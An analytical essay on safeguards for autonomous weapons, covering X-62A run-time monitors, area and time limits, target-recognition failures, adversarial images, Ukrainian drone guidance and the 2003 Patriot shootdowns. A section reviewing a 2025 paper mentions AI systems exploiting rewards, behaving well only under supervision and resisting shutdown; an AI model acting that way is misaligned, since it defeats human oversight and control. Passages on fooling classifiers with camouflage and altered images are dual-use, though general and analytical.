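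Operational F-16s have used the same idea to protect human pilots since 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System levelled the wings and pulled up. Here the untrusted controller was a human pilot, and the system worked without determining why he had stopped flying.

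### What the limits guarantee

On the X-62A, the monitor tracks quantities such as airspeed, roll rate, load on the airframe and the angle at which the wing meets the air. Engineers set limits on these that are tighter than the F-16's own, so that a safety pilot has room to recover. If the monitor, sensors and backup work, the limits hold whatever the agent does.

The limits do not determine which way the agent turns, whether it fires or what it fires at. An agent could lose every fight, or attack the wrong aircraft, without tripping any of them. The team trained its agents to respect weapons engagement zones and to fire only along clear lines, and tested whether they complied. The Defense Department said this work came "in advance of formal verification methods". Hobbs and colleagues point out in their tutorial that penalties during training don't guarantee safe behaviour in operation. The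 evidence that the agents will follow the firing rules is therefore the short record of clean flights, whereas airspeed and load are also subject to enforced limits.

For the quantities it covers, the method addresses Wallach's complaint about retesting with less work than proof requires, because nobody has to redo the assurance argument when the agent changes. An official at the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. Conventional testing could hardly keep up with changes that fast. Civil aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only when it is expected about once in a billion flight hours, and Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that showing autonomous control is safe by traditional means may take hundreds of billions of hours. Valpiani told Breaking Defense that no route yet exists to certify an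 aircraft flown by machine learning. The tutorial presents run-time assurance as a possible near-term route, and a standard for its use in uncrewed aircraft already exists.

A monitor that enforces limits can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the ground-collision system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Limits can also conflict. An aircraft about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area may have to break one limit to keep the other, so someone has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

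The X-62A's last backup was also a human pilot in the cockpit. The test that Hobbs and colleagues planned in 2022 allowed only daylight, good weather and no enemy, and the safety pilot was to take over whenever conditions departed from the plan. A combat aircraft could not count on any of these conditions, and an uncrewed one would have no safety pilot.

### Uncrewed aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force has since begun to fly such aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters on strikes and reconnaissance or to act as decoys. General Atomics first flew its prototype, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025, according to Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests later that year.

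In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had integrated outside suppliers' mission autonomy software into both types. The YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it commands (Air Force Times, *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration*, 2026). By September the YFQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters (Trevithick, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, 2026). In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions, and the aircraft's own software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (ExecutiveGov, *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*). The same article reports that the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

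These flights show that the software can carry out a human's orders without a pilot on board. They are weaker evidence about machine-learning weapons, because mission autonomy software need not use machine learning and the combat was simulated. The Air Force values being able to swap one supplier's algorithms for another's quickly, which makes safeguards that still work after a swap more attractive.

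Work with pilots on board also continues. The X-62A has flown 27 autonomous intercepts in which an agent received targeting data from a live infrared sensor, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying an otherwise standard F-16 whose pilot can switch between human and software control. Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how trustworthy combat AI would be in a real war.

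Those questions are harder to leave to a human supervisor when decisions must be made quickly. Kendall argued in 2023 that people could watch what the software was doing, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". He was talking about winning fights, but a supervisor who is too slow for that will often be too slow to prevent a mistake. An automatic monitor can react in time, provided that engineers can specify what it should detect.

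### Limits on area, time and target

Limits on where and how long a weapon operates can work like the altitude floor. They require a quantity the weapon can measure, a margin for recovery and a safe backup action. For a loitering munition, the backup might be to turn back, or to disarm and come down somewhere empty. Suppose one flies at 50 m/s and can turn with a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s². Its turning radius is v²/a = 250 m, so if it is heading straight for the edge of its permitted area, it must start turning at least 250 m before the edge. If it may also attack near the edge, the margin has to cover its blast radius.

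An area limit depends on accurate position data, which an enemy can interfere with. Hobbs and colleagues list the loss of satellite navigation among the events that could take their test aircraft out of its permitted airspace. False position signals would be worse, because the weapon could be outside its permitted area while its navigation system placed it inside. A sensible design would compare several sources of position data and abandon the attack when they disagree.

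Enforcing a time limit takes little more than a clock. Scholz and Galliott, in *AI in Weapons*, note that the United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and instead chose mines that can destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period. These mines no longer threaten a farmer who returns years later, but while active they are no better than ordinary mines at telling a soldier from a child.

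Limits of this kind reduce the number of chances to make a mistake but don't improve any single decision. Suppose a recogniser misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 1,000 as a tank. On a mission that passes 2,000 civilian vehicles, the commander should expect two mistakes. If the commander shrinks the area and duration until the weapon passes only 20, the expected number falls to 0.02, or one mistake in 50 missions. But if fog raises the error rate to 40 per cent, the commander should expect eight mistakes from the same 20 vehicles. A weapon carrying two munitions could act on at most two of them, however badly the recogniser performs.

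Some limits on target type can be enforced more reliably than others. A ship's defensive gun that may fire only at objects approaching faster than 300 m/s cannot engage a fishing boat, because radar measures speed directly. A rule that a weapon may attack only tanks does not guarantee that it will spare other objects if the rule depends on the learned recogniser to identify tanks.

### Weapons that refuse

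Scholz and Galliott, who work in Australian defence research, propose a limit that does depend on recognition. People would give their "minimally-just" weapon its target, and the weapon would check only for reasons not to strike. If it unexpectedly detected a Red Cross emblem, a protected site or a sign of surrender in the target area, it would override the order and follow a failsafe instruction. They contrast this with Arkin's ethical governor, which is meant to work out everything the law permits. They think a minimally-just weapon might have spared a Red Cross facility hit by a missile, or a passenger train that crossed a bridge just as a guided bomb arrived.

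The proposal is appealing because even an imperfect veto can save civilians without endangering others. If the recogniser misses an emblem, the weapon strikes as it would have done anyway. If it sees one that isn't there, the attack fails and the target survives. However, a missile that turns away still has to land somewhere, and commanders may check less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes. Scholz and Galliott concede that operators of more ambitious systems may similarly lose the skill of making hard decisions.

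One objection is that fighters will paint red crosses on their vehicles. Scholz and Galliott answer that this is the war crime of perfidy, and that an army can check suspicious emblems with the Red Cross. Their weapon would veto an attack only if it detected an emblem that the people choosing the target had not already considered, and a log would record their decision for later review. The commander could therefore still attack a false hospital, but the veto would not protect a real hospital that the commander had wrongly judged to be false.

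Another objection is that someone might hide an emblem from a weapon with markings that fool neural networks. In one experiment, researchers added marks resembling wear to a stop sign and made a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign every time. Scholz and Galliott cite a second group that tested a different kind of network on the doctored signs and found no errors. They conclude that a trick that works from every angle and distance is hard to imagine, though they ask for more research. Two small experiments on road signs can't settle whether the trick would work on emblems seen through smoke and dust. But the objection is less damaging than it looks, because a weapon that missed the emblem would only do what it would have done without the veto.

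I expect false alarms to cause more trouble, given the pilots' attitude to unnecessary pull-ups. An army whose missiles often turned away from lawful targets would be tempted to disable the veto, and the veto's designers might make it less sensitive to prevent that.

### What remains inside the fence

The limits discussed so far differ mainly in what the monitor has to establish:

| Limit | What the monitor must establish | Means |
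|---|---|---|
| Altitude or area | The weapon's position | Measurement |
| Duration or number of shots | Time elapsed or munitions used | Clock or counter |
| Only fast-approaching objects | Speed and direction | Measurement |
| No attack on listed hospitals | The target's position, compared with a list | Measurement, if the list is complete |
| No attack on marked ambulances | Whether an image shows an emblem | Recognition of a standard sign |
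| Only tanks | Whether an image shows a tank | Recognition |
| No attack on people who surrender | What a person means by a gesture | Recognition and interpretation |

A weapon can stay within every measured limit and still attack an unlisted clinic or mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle. The X-62A flights did not test whether a learned system can avoid such mistakes. The opponent in the dogfights was an F-16 that the team had sent up, so the agent did not have to find an enemy among civilian aircraft.

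A commander can sometimes make recognition less important by choosing the fence well. In open sea with no civilian vessels, a weapon whose recogniser can't tell a warship from a ferry will not hit a ferry. But the commander must know that the area is clear of civilians, and it must stay clear until the weapon switches off. That is easier to judge for ten minutes than ten hours, and for a small area than a large one. In a town, people move in and out of the fence all the time, so their safety depends on the recogniser again.

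## A target-recognition algorithm that failed outside its training conditions

Where a fence can't keep civilians out, their safety depends on how the recogniser performs in conditions outside its training. Armed forces publish very little about this. The best-known result comes from December 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his account.

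The program did well at first, when its sensor searched for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. "It actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time," Simpson said. He was more worried that the program had reported 90 per cent confidence. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and thought the Air Force should continue with automatic recognition.

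Almost nothing else is public. Simpson did not name the model or the data set, or give the number of images, the accuracy in the original conditions or a definition of "accurate". The 90 per cent was the program's confidence in answers that were mostly wrong, though it is easy to misread as its accuracy before the sensor data changed. Air Force Times described the result in 2026 as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One's account mentions only a change of sensor data.

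These gaps limit what anyone can conclude. If the program got 5 images right out of 20, its true accuracy could be from 9 to 49 per cent, whereas with 500 right out of 2,000 the range would be 23 to 27 per cent. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed at once. If an image counted as correct only when the program found every missile in it, a program that found each missile 70 per cent of the time would score just 24 per cent on images with four missiles (0.7⁴). The test is good evidence that performance can collapse, but it doesn't show how much of the collapse was due to the angle.

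### How a change of conditions breaks a model

Training reduces a model's average error on the images it receives. If those images show missile launchers only from the side, the model may respond to wheels or to the outline of a raised tube. Training doesn't penalise it for relying on wheels, because doing so causes no errors on side views. From above, the wheels are hidden and the launcher is a long rectangle, much like a lorry.

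Standard testing can hide this kind of failure. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe the common practice of randomly splitting one data set into training and test sets. If every photograph in the data set was taken at an oblique angle, so was every test photograph, and a high score shows only that the model handles oblique photographs.

Conditions can also shift because the mix of objects changes, even if each object looks just as it did in the test. Suppose a recogniser flags 95 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of other vehicles. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 99 per cent of the flagged vehicles are launchers. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, 10,000 vehicles would include 100 launchers, of which it flags 95, and 9,900 other vehicles, of which it flags 99. Just over half of the flagged vehicles are therefore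 not launchers, although the recogniser's error rates are the same as in the test. Colijn and Podar also describe a case where the right answer itself changes, for instance because an army adopts new uniforms.

Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting and intelligence platform, identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's reported accuracy falls below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The article gives no figure for analysts in the same conditions, so some of the drop may be due to images that nobody could read. Still, a drop this large makes Simpson's result seem less like an anomaly.

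### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A classifier calculates its confidence from its scores. In a typical network, the last step raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. If an image scores 4 for "launcher", 1.2 for "lorry" and 1 for "neither", the results are 54.6, 3.3 and 2.7, and the confidence in "launcher" is 54.6 out of 60.6, or 90 per cent. This step always divides 100 per cent among the labels on the list, even for an image unlike anything in the training set, so such an image can easily get 90 per cent for one label.

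A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. A user who trusted the Air Force program's confidence would have expected about 10 mistakes in 100 identifications and got about 75. Such overconfidence defeats an obvious safeguard, letting a weapon act only when its confidence exceeds, say, 85 per cent and referring other cases to a person. If the program's confidence was typically 90 per cent, the person would have seen few of its mistakes.

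Ordinary training tends to produce overconfidence. Doubling all three scores in the example would raise the confidence from 90 to 99.4 per cent without any new evidence. When the label is right, training counts the higher confidence as a smaller error, so it keeps pushing scores apart even after the labels are correct. Engineers can correct much of this overconfidence by dividing the scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on images held back from training. But a constant fitted to oblique images may not suit vertical ones, so calibration can fail under the same shift that ruins accuracy.

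### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is the p for which this chance is 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. This rule lies behind the earlier figures for recogniser A in clear weather and for the X-62A's flights. Every failure in the test raises the number of trials needed:

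| Failures in the test | Upper bound on failure rate | Trials to show less than 1% | Trials to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 105,000 |

The trials have to be independent, so 300 frames from a video of one lorry count for little more than one trial. The trials also have to come from the conditions of use. A separate 1 per cent bound for each combination of four viewing angles, four kinds of weather, five backgrounds, two sensors and three degrees of camouflage requires 144,000 clean trials, 300 for each of the 480 combinations. Driverless-car engineers can collect more pictures of pedestrians and streetlights fairly easily, but, as Defense One points out, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to get.

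Even a perfect record on all 480 combinations would not limit how often the recogniser fails against an enemy. The bound applies to the average failure rate over cases drawn at random from fixed conditions, and an enemy chooses cases on purpose. Suppose one unusual paint scheme always defeats the recogniser, and one vehicle in 100,000 has it. A test with 30,000 random vehicles has only a 26 per cent chance of including one. The testers will probably see no failure and will correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the enemy then finds out about the scheme and paints every vehicle that way, the recogniser will fail every time.

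Image recognition may already have failed in a similar way on aircraft. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, says that after Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian air bases in 2025, Russian crews painted their planes differently and put tyres on them to confuse image recognition. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which quotes her, does not report whether this worked.

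The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) treats AI as different from the aircraft and missiles that the US Air Force has decades of experience testing. US policy calls for tests against adversaries who adapt, but testers can imitate only the countermeasures they think of.

### Small changes that mislead a classifier

An enemy may be able to fool a recognition system without even using new paint. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which slight changes to a picture led a network to label a school bus an ostrich, or a turtle a rifle. In another experiment, researchers altered the light falling on a real stop sign in a way people would hardly notice, and a system read it as a 30 mph speed limit sign.

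The usual explanation is that many tiny effects add up. A network builds its scores from thousands of weighted pixel values. In a simple example, a score combines 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and every pixel changes by 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.1. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, it moves by 10, though the picture looks almost the same to a person. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum but often behave much like one when the changes are small. Random noise will practically never push the score in one direction at every pixel, so a tester can run thousands of noisy images and learn nothing about this weakness.

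Engineers can train networks on altered images, which makes them harder to mislead, and can sometimes prove that small changes to an image will not alter its label. Amoroso and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that no patches exist, because the weakness is inherent in deep learning. Still, these methods give only partial protection, and the 2026 verification competition showed how much they can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Armed forces don't normally publish comparable figures for target recognisers.

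An enemy can also interfere before the weapon flies. Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the Air Force's intelligence chief warned, three months before Simpson spoke, that adversaries may try to corrupt training data. Attackers can manipulate explanations too. Amoroso and colleagues describe a classifier that still labelled a slightly altered picture of a truck correctly, but whose explanation module attributed the label to the cloudy sky. An operator relying on that explanation would have rejected a correct label.

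Amoroso and colleagues conclude from this that a person should remain in the decision as a "fail-safe", since no human operator would mistake a bus for an ostrich. This argument works well for errors that only machines make, but it is weaker for inflatable tanks and dummy guns, which are built to fool people and also deceive software. The person must also see the image in time to act, and jamming often prevents this in Ukraine.

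### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Terminal guidance, also called last-mile navigation, steers a drone through the final stretch of its attack. Usually, the pilot finds a target in the video feed and locks on to it. Software in the drone then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person selects the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here, but it depends on learned machine vision in combat.

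The most widely repeated figure comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. According to the study, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025) reported this as a three- or four-fold improvement. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. It also reports that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so the same result would multiply their success rate by between 1.4 and 2.7. A strike within a "reasonable radius" counts as a success, whether or not it hits a vulnerable part of the target.

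Even if the figure is right, it mostly reflects the software's steering rather than its ability to recognise targets. The pilot recognises the target first, and once the drone steers itself, jamming, video delays of two or three seconds and clumsy piloting matter less.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using drones with machine learning at scale in early June 2025. It describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. One clip can't establish how often trackers fail this way. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told the media that the technology was still "raw". He said it usually worked on long-range fixed-wing drones but had trouble with moving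 targets, and that the cameras on small attack drones couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away.

ZIR System, another manufacturer, told CSIS that its kit detects and locks on to targets from 1 km. Different cameras could explain much of the disagreement. If a camera spreads 1,280 pixels across a 90-degree view, a 6-metre vehicle appears about 8 pixels wide at 500 metres and 4 at 1 km. With a zoom lens, the same vehicle covers far more pixels. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes unreliable when a target covers only a few pixels.

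Reported performance is worse when the software has to find targets by itself. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, despite plentiful footage of Russian tanks to train on. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting gets "less than half" of targets because they are camouflaged. His estimate carries some weight because it doesn't make his product look good. By contrast, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems told Euromaidan Press that its model identifies Russian targets with "over 80% certainty". His demonstration showed a percentage above each vehicle, lower for those further away. These percentages look like confidence scores, and the Air Force program's confidence score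 was higher.

Use of AI-guided drones has grown since mid-2025. The website Trench Art reports that small attack drones began to receive AI guidance on a large scale in 2025 and mid-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on a Russian drone team in some warehouses near the border. After jamming had brought down two ordinary drones, a pilot locked a semi-autonomous Bumblebee on to one of the buildings. It lost its link close to the ground but carried on and exploded against the outer wall, while a second drone filmed. It is unknown whether the explosion hurt anyone. The manufacturer's documents list more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but that figure doesn't show how often the drones hit their targets.

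Newer drones may leave the choice of target to software. A Janes analyst cited in Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026) says Ukrainian Hornet drones fly towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, then use AI to find Russian military targets and steer themselves on to them. A Hornet is an autonomous weapon system if nobody confirms its target. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert has described a Russian swarm drone that selects targets without an operator's approval. Yet every Ukrainian company that spoke to Air Force Times said it leaves the final decision to a person. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error on a 200 km flight could endanger civilians or the drone's own side.

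Hardly any of these accounts measures how often the software picks the wrong object, which is what matters most for civilians. A drone could hit 80 per cent of the objects it locks on to even if one in ten of those objects is a farm vehicle. Recognising the type of object correctly may not be enough, because ZIR's model can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as infantry, artillery and tanks, and correctly labelling a minivan doesn't show who is inside. The Australian Army Research Centre observes that systematic study of uncrewed systems in Ukraine has not kept pace with their use.

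### Wider data, faster updates and a check for unfamiliar images

Simpson's diagnosis implies that engineers should train on images from more angles and sensors, and Ukrainian experience suggests this often works. The makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, and then they update every station remotely. The US manufacturer Skydio raised the maximum altitude at which its drones can navigate without GPS, from 30 to 300 metres, by using better vision techniques and its own large data store. Engineers can therefore reduce the problem of changing conditions, sometimes quickly.

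Fast updates can help only after somebody has noticed the change, and in a war the enemy may get several days of advantage from each new trick. They also leave little time for testing. An army that replaces its model every week would need more than 4,000 independent, failure-free trials a day to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 before the next replacement. It could perhaps manage 300 in the week, which, without a failure, would show a rate below 1 per cent for that week's conditions. Synthetic images are cheaper, but engineers generate them from real data, so they may have the same gaps.

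A separate check can look for inputs unlike the training data and stop the weapon from acting on them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images are familiar and the recogniser gets 2 per cent of them wrong, while 100 are unfamiliar and it gets 75 per cent wrong, as in the Air Force test. Without a check, it makes 93 mistakes. A check that stops 95 per cent of the unfamiliar images and 5 per cent of the familiar ones leaves about 21 mistakes, but also blocks 45 usable images. A simpler check might have worked for the Air Force program. Data on which sensor is in use and at what angle are generally available on an aircraft, so software could refuse any image from outside the tested range, much as the X-62A's safety system enforces limits on altitude and speed.

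The 95 per cent is an assumption, though, and engineers can measure it only on the unfamiliar images they think to include. A check like this suits accidental differences such as snow, a new camera or a strange angle, but is much less useful against deception, because a good inflatable tank is designed to look familiar. The check also depends on a safe backup action, which a drone over a town may not have.

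### The 2025 paper on technical risks

Colijn and Podar go much further than brittle recognition. Their white paper lists nine technical risks and concludes that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons. It contains no experiments. The argument rests on general AI literature and invented scenarios, and the evidence for the nine risks is very uneven:

| Risk | Evidence from target recognition or weapons | Other evidence |
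|---|---|---|
| Opacity and loss of accuracy as conditions change | The Air Force test, the Maven figures and field reports from Ukraine | Extensive research on image models |
| Exploiting a badly chosen reward or rule; learning the wrong goal | The paper offers only invented scenarios | Experiments with learning agents, often in games and simulations |
| Behaving well only under supervision; resisting shutdown | The paper offers only invented scenarios | Theory, and experiments with large language models |

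Several of the scenarios assume a weapon unlike a frozen recogniser. In one, a system attacks building sites and fireworks because its task is to reduce the sound of gunfire. It would have to choose its own kinds of target in pursuit of a reward, which a model that labels images does not do. The concern is more relevant to agents like those on the X-62A, which typically learn from rewards and could exploit a badly designed one in training. In another scenario, a weapon that adapts during a conflict starts to attack bridges and power plants. That is a reason to forbid learning in the field, but it doesn't show that frozen models would do the same.

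Colijn and Podar also use the term "grokking" for systems that adapt to complex environments in unforeseen ways. Researchers normally use it for a network that suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. This happens during training, so a model with fixed weights can't do it on a battlefield.

People can measure what they do not understand, although Colijn and Podar claim otherwise. The 3/n bound requires no knowledge of how a system works, and doctors measured the effects of aspirin long before anyone could explain them. Their argument is stronger when they write about conditions that change or that an enemy chooses, because measurement does fail then. They are also right that testers may not know what to look for.

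Their warning that a weapon might resist being switched off concerns systems that plan over many steps and treat a recall as an obstacle. The warning could become important if armed forces give such systems control of weapons. Commanders in Ukraine already have weapons they can't recall, but for a simpler reason. Once jamming cuts the link to a drone that has locked on to its target, an order to stop can't reach it.

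## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and what the operators did not understand

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence crews shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. The crews were at the controls and could have held their fire, unlike the pilot of a drone that has lost its radio link. The accidents are therefore a hard test of the view that safety should rest on the people using a weapon.

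Patriot's radar tracks objects, its computer sorts them into types such as aircraft and ballistic missiles, and its launchers fire interceptors. Engineers had written the sorting criteria, and the system used no machine learning. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered, and when it entered service in 1984 the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which leave too little time for a person to manage each step.

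In 1992 Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had warned against relying on the automatic mode, but nobody acted on his advice. He has an interest in showing that he was right, but the official inquiries support much of his account.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings on the shootdown.

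The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the launch.

The crew could make one check from their own equipment, using an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio signal that a working transponder on a friendly aircraft answers. The battery sent the encrypted signal, known as Mode 4, and received no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes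 for it. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The crew had poor contact with the people who knew that friendly aircraft were returning. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a better picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

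Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board wanted much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

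US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the rules of engagement themselves among the causes. It also criticised the planning of the aircraft's route for not taking the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

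### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready, which gave people a chance to check each target again. But on 2 April, ten days after the first accident, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 Hornet back to his ship from central Iraq.

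There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's version. One battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded it was under attack. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

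In Hawley's version, electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know that this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Nobody has explained why the missile it fired hit the Hornet, though Scharre suggests that the interceptor's seeker may have locked on to the nearest aircraft.

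The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, and the public record doesn't settle the question. In both accounts, people had the authority to prevent the launch but misunderstood the situation. If Central Command is right, the operators treated matching reports as independent confirmation, although two radars of the same design can make the same error for the same reason. If Hawley is right, the precaution that commanders had added after the Tornado shootdown caused an order to prepare to have the effect of an order to fire.

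An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and certainly destroyed eight and probably the ninth. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot had to stop.

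This ratio, like the share of missile launchers among the vehicles on a road, determines how much to trust an alarm. Suppose that Patriot recognises every real missile and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of friendly sorties, as could happen if one flight in 100 looked like a missile's and one transponder in ten failed to reply. It would then raise 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so an alarm would have a 9 in 50, or 18 per cent, chance of being real. A crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong more than four times out of five, even though the computer classified 99.9 per cent of friendly sorties correctly.

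| Friendly sorties wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real missiles flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 4.1 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.001% | 0.41 | 9 | 96% |

Besides the nine missiles already counted, Iraq fired six that crews left alone because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Including those six raises the share of alarms that were real from 18 per cent to only 27 per cent.

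Patriot's record was better than the 0.1 per cent example. Two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, or one friendly aircraft engaged for every 20,500 sorties. That figure leaves out any false alarms that did not lead to a launch. It also treats a sortie as a single chance of error, whereas an aircraft might pass several batteries, each tracking it repeatedly. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two false alarms on average.

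The alarm that led to the Tornado's loss was even less credible. A Central Command spokeswoman said Iraq had launched two types of ballistic missile, unguided rockets and one cruise missile. If her list was complete, Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, and every alarm for one was false, however accurate the computer was. A crew told how unlikely such a missile was would have had reason to doubt the symbol, even with a silent transponder.

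Sending the IFF signal again could not have helped, because a transponder without power never replies. A useful second check has to fail for different reasons from the first, such as a call to someone with a list of returning flights. In the 0.1 per cent example, suppose this call clears 95 per cent of the friendly aircraft and never clears a missile. The 41 false alarms then fall to about two, and the chance that a remaining alarm is real rises from 18 to 81 per cent. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the communications equipment to make that check quickly.

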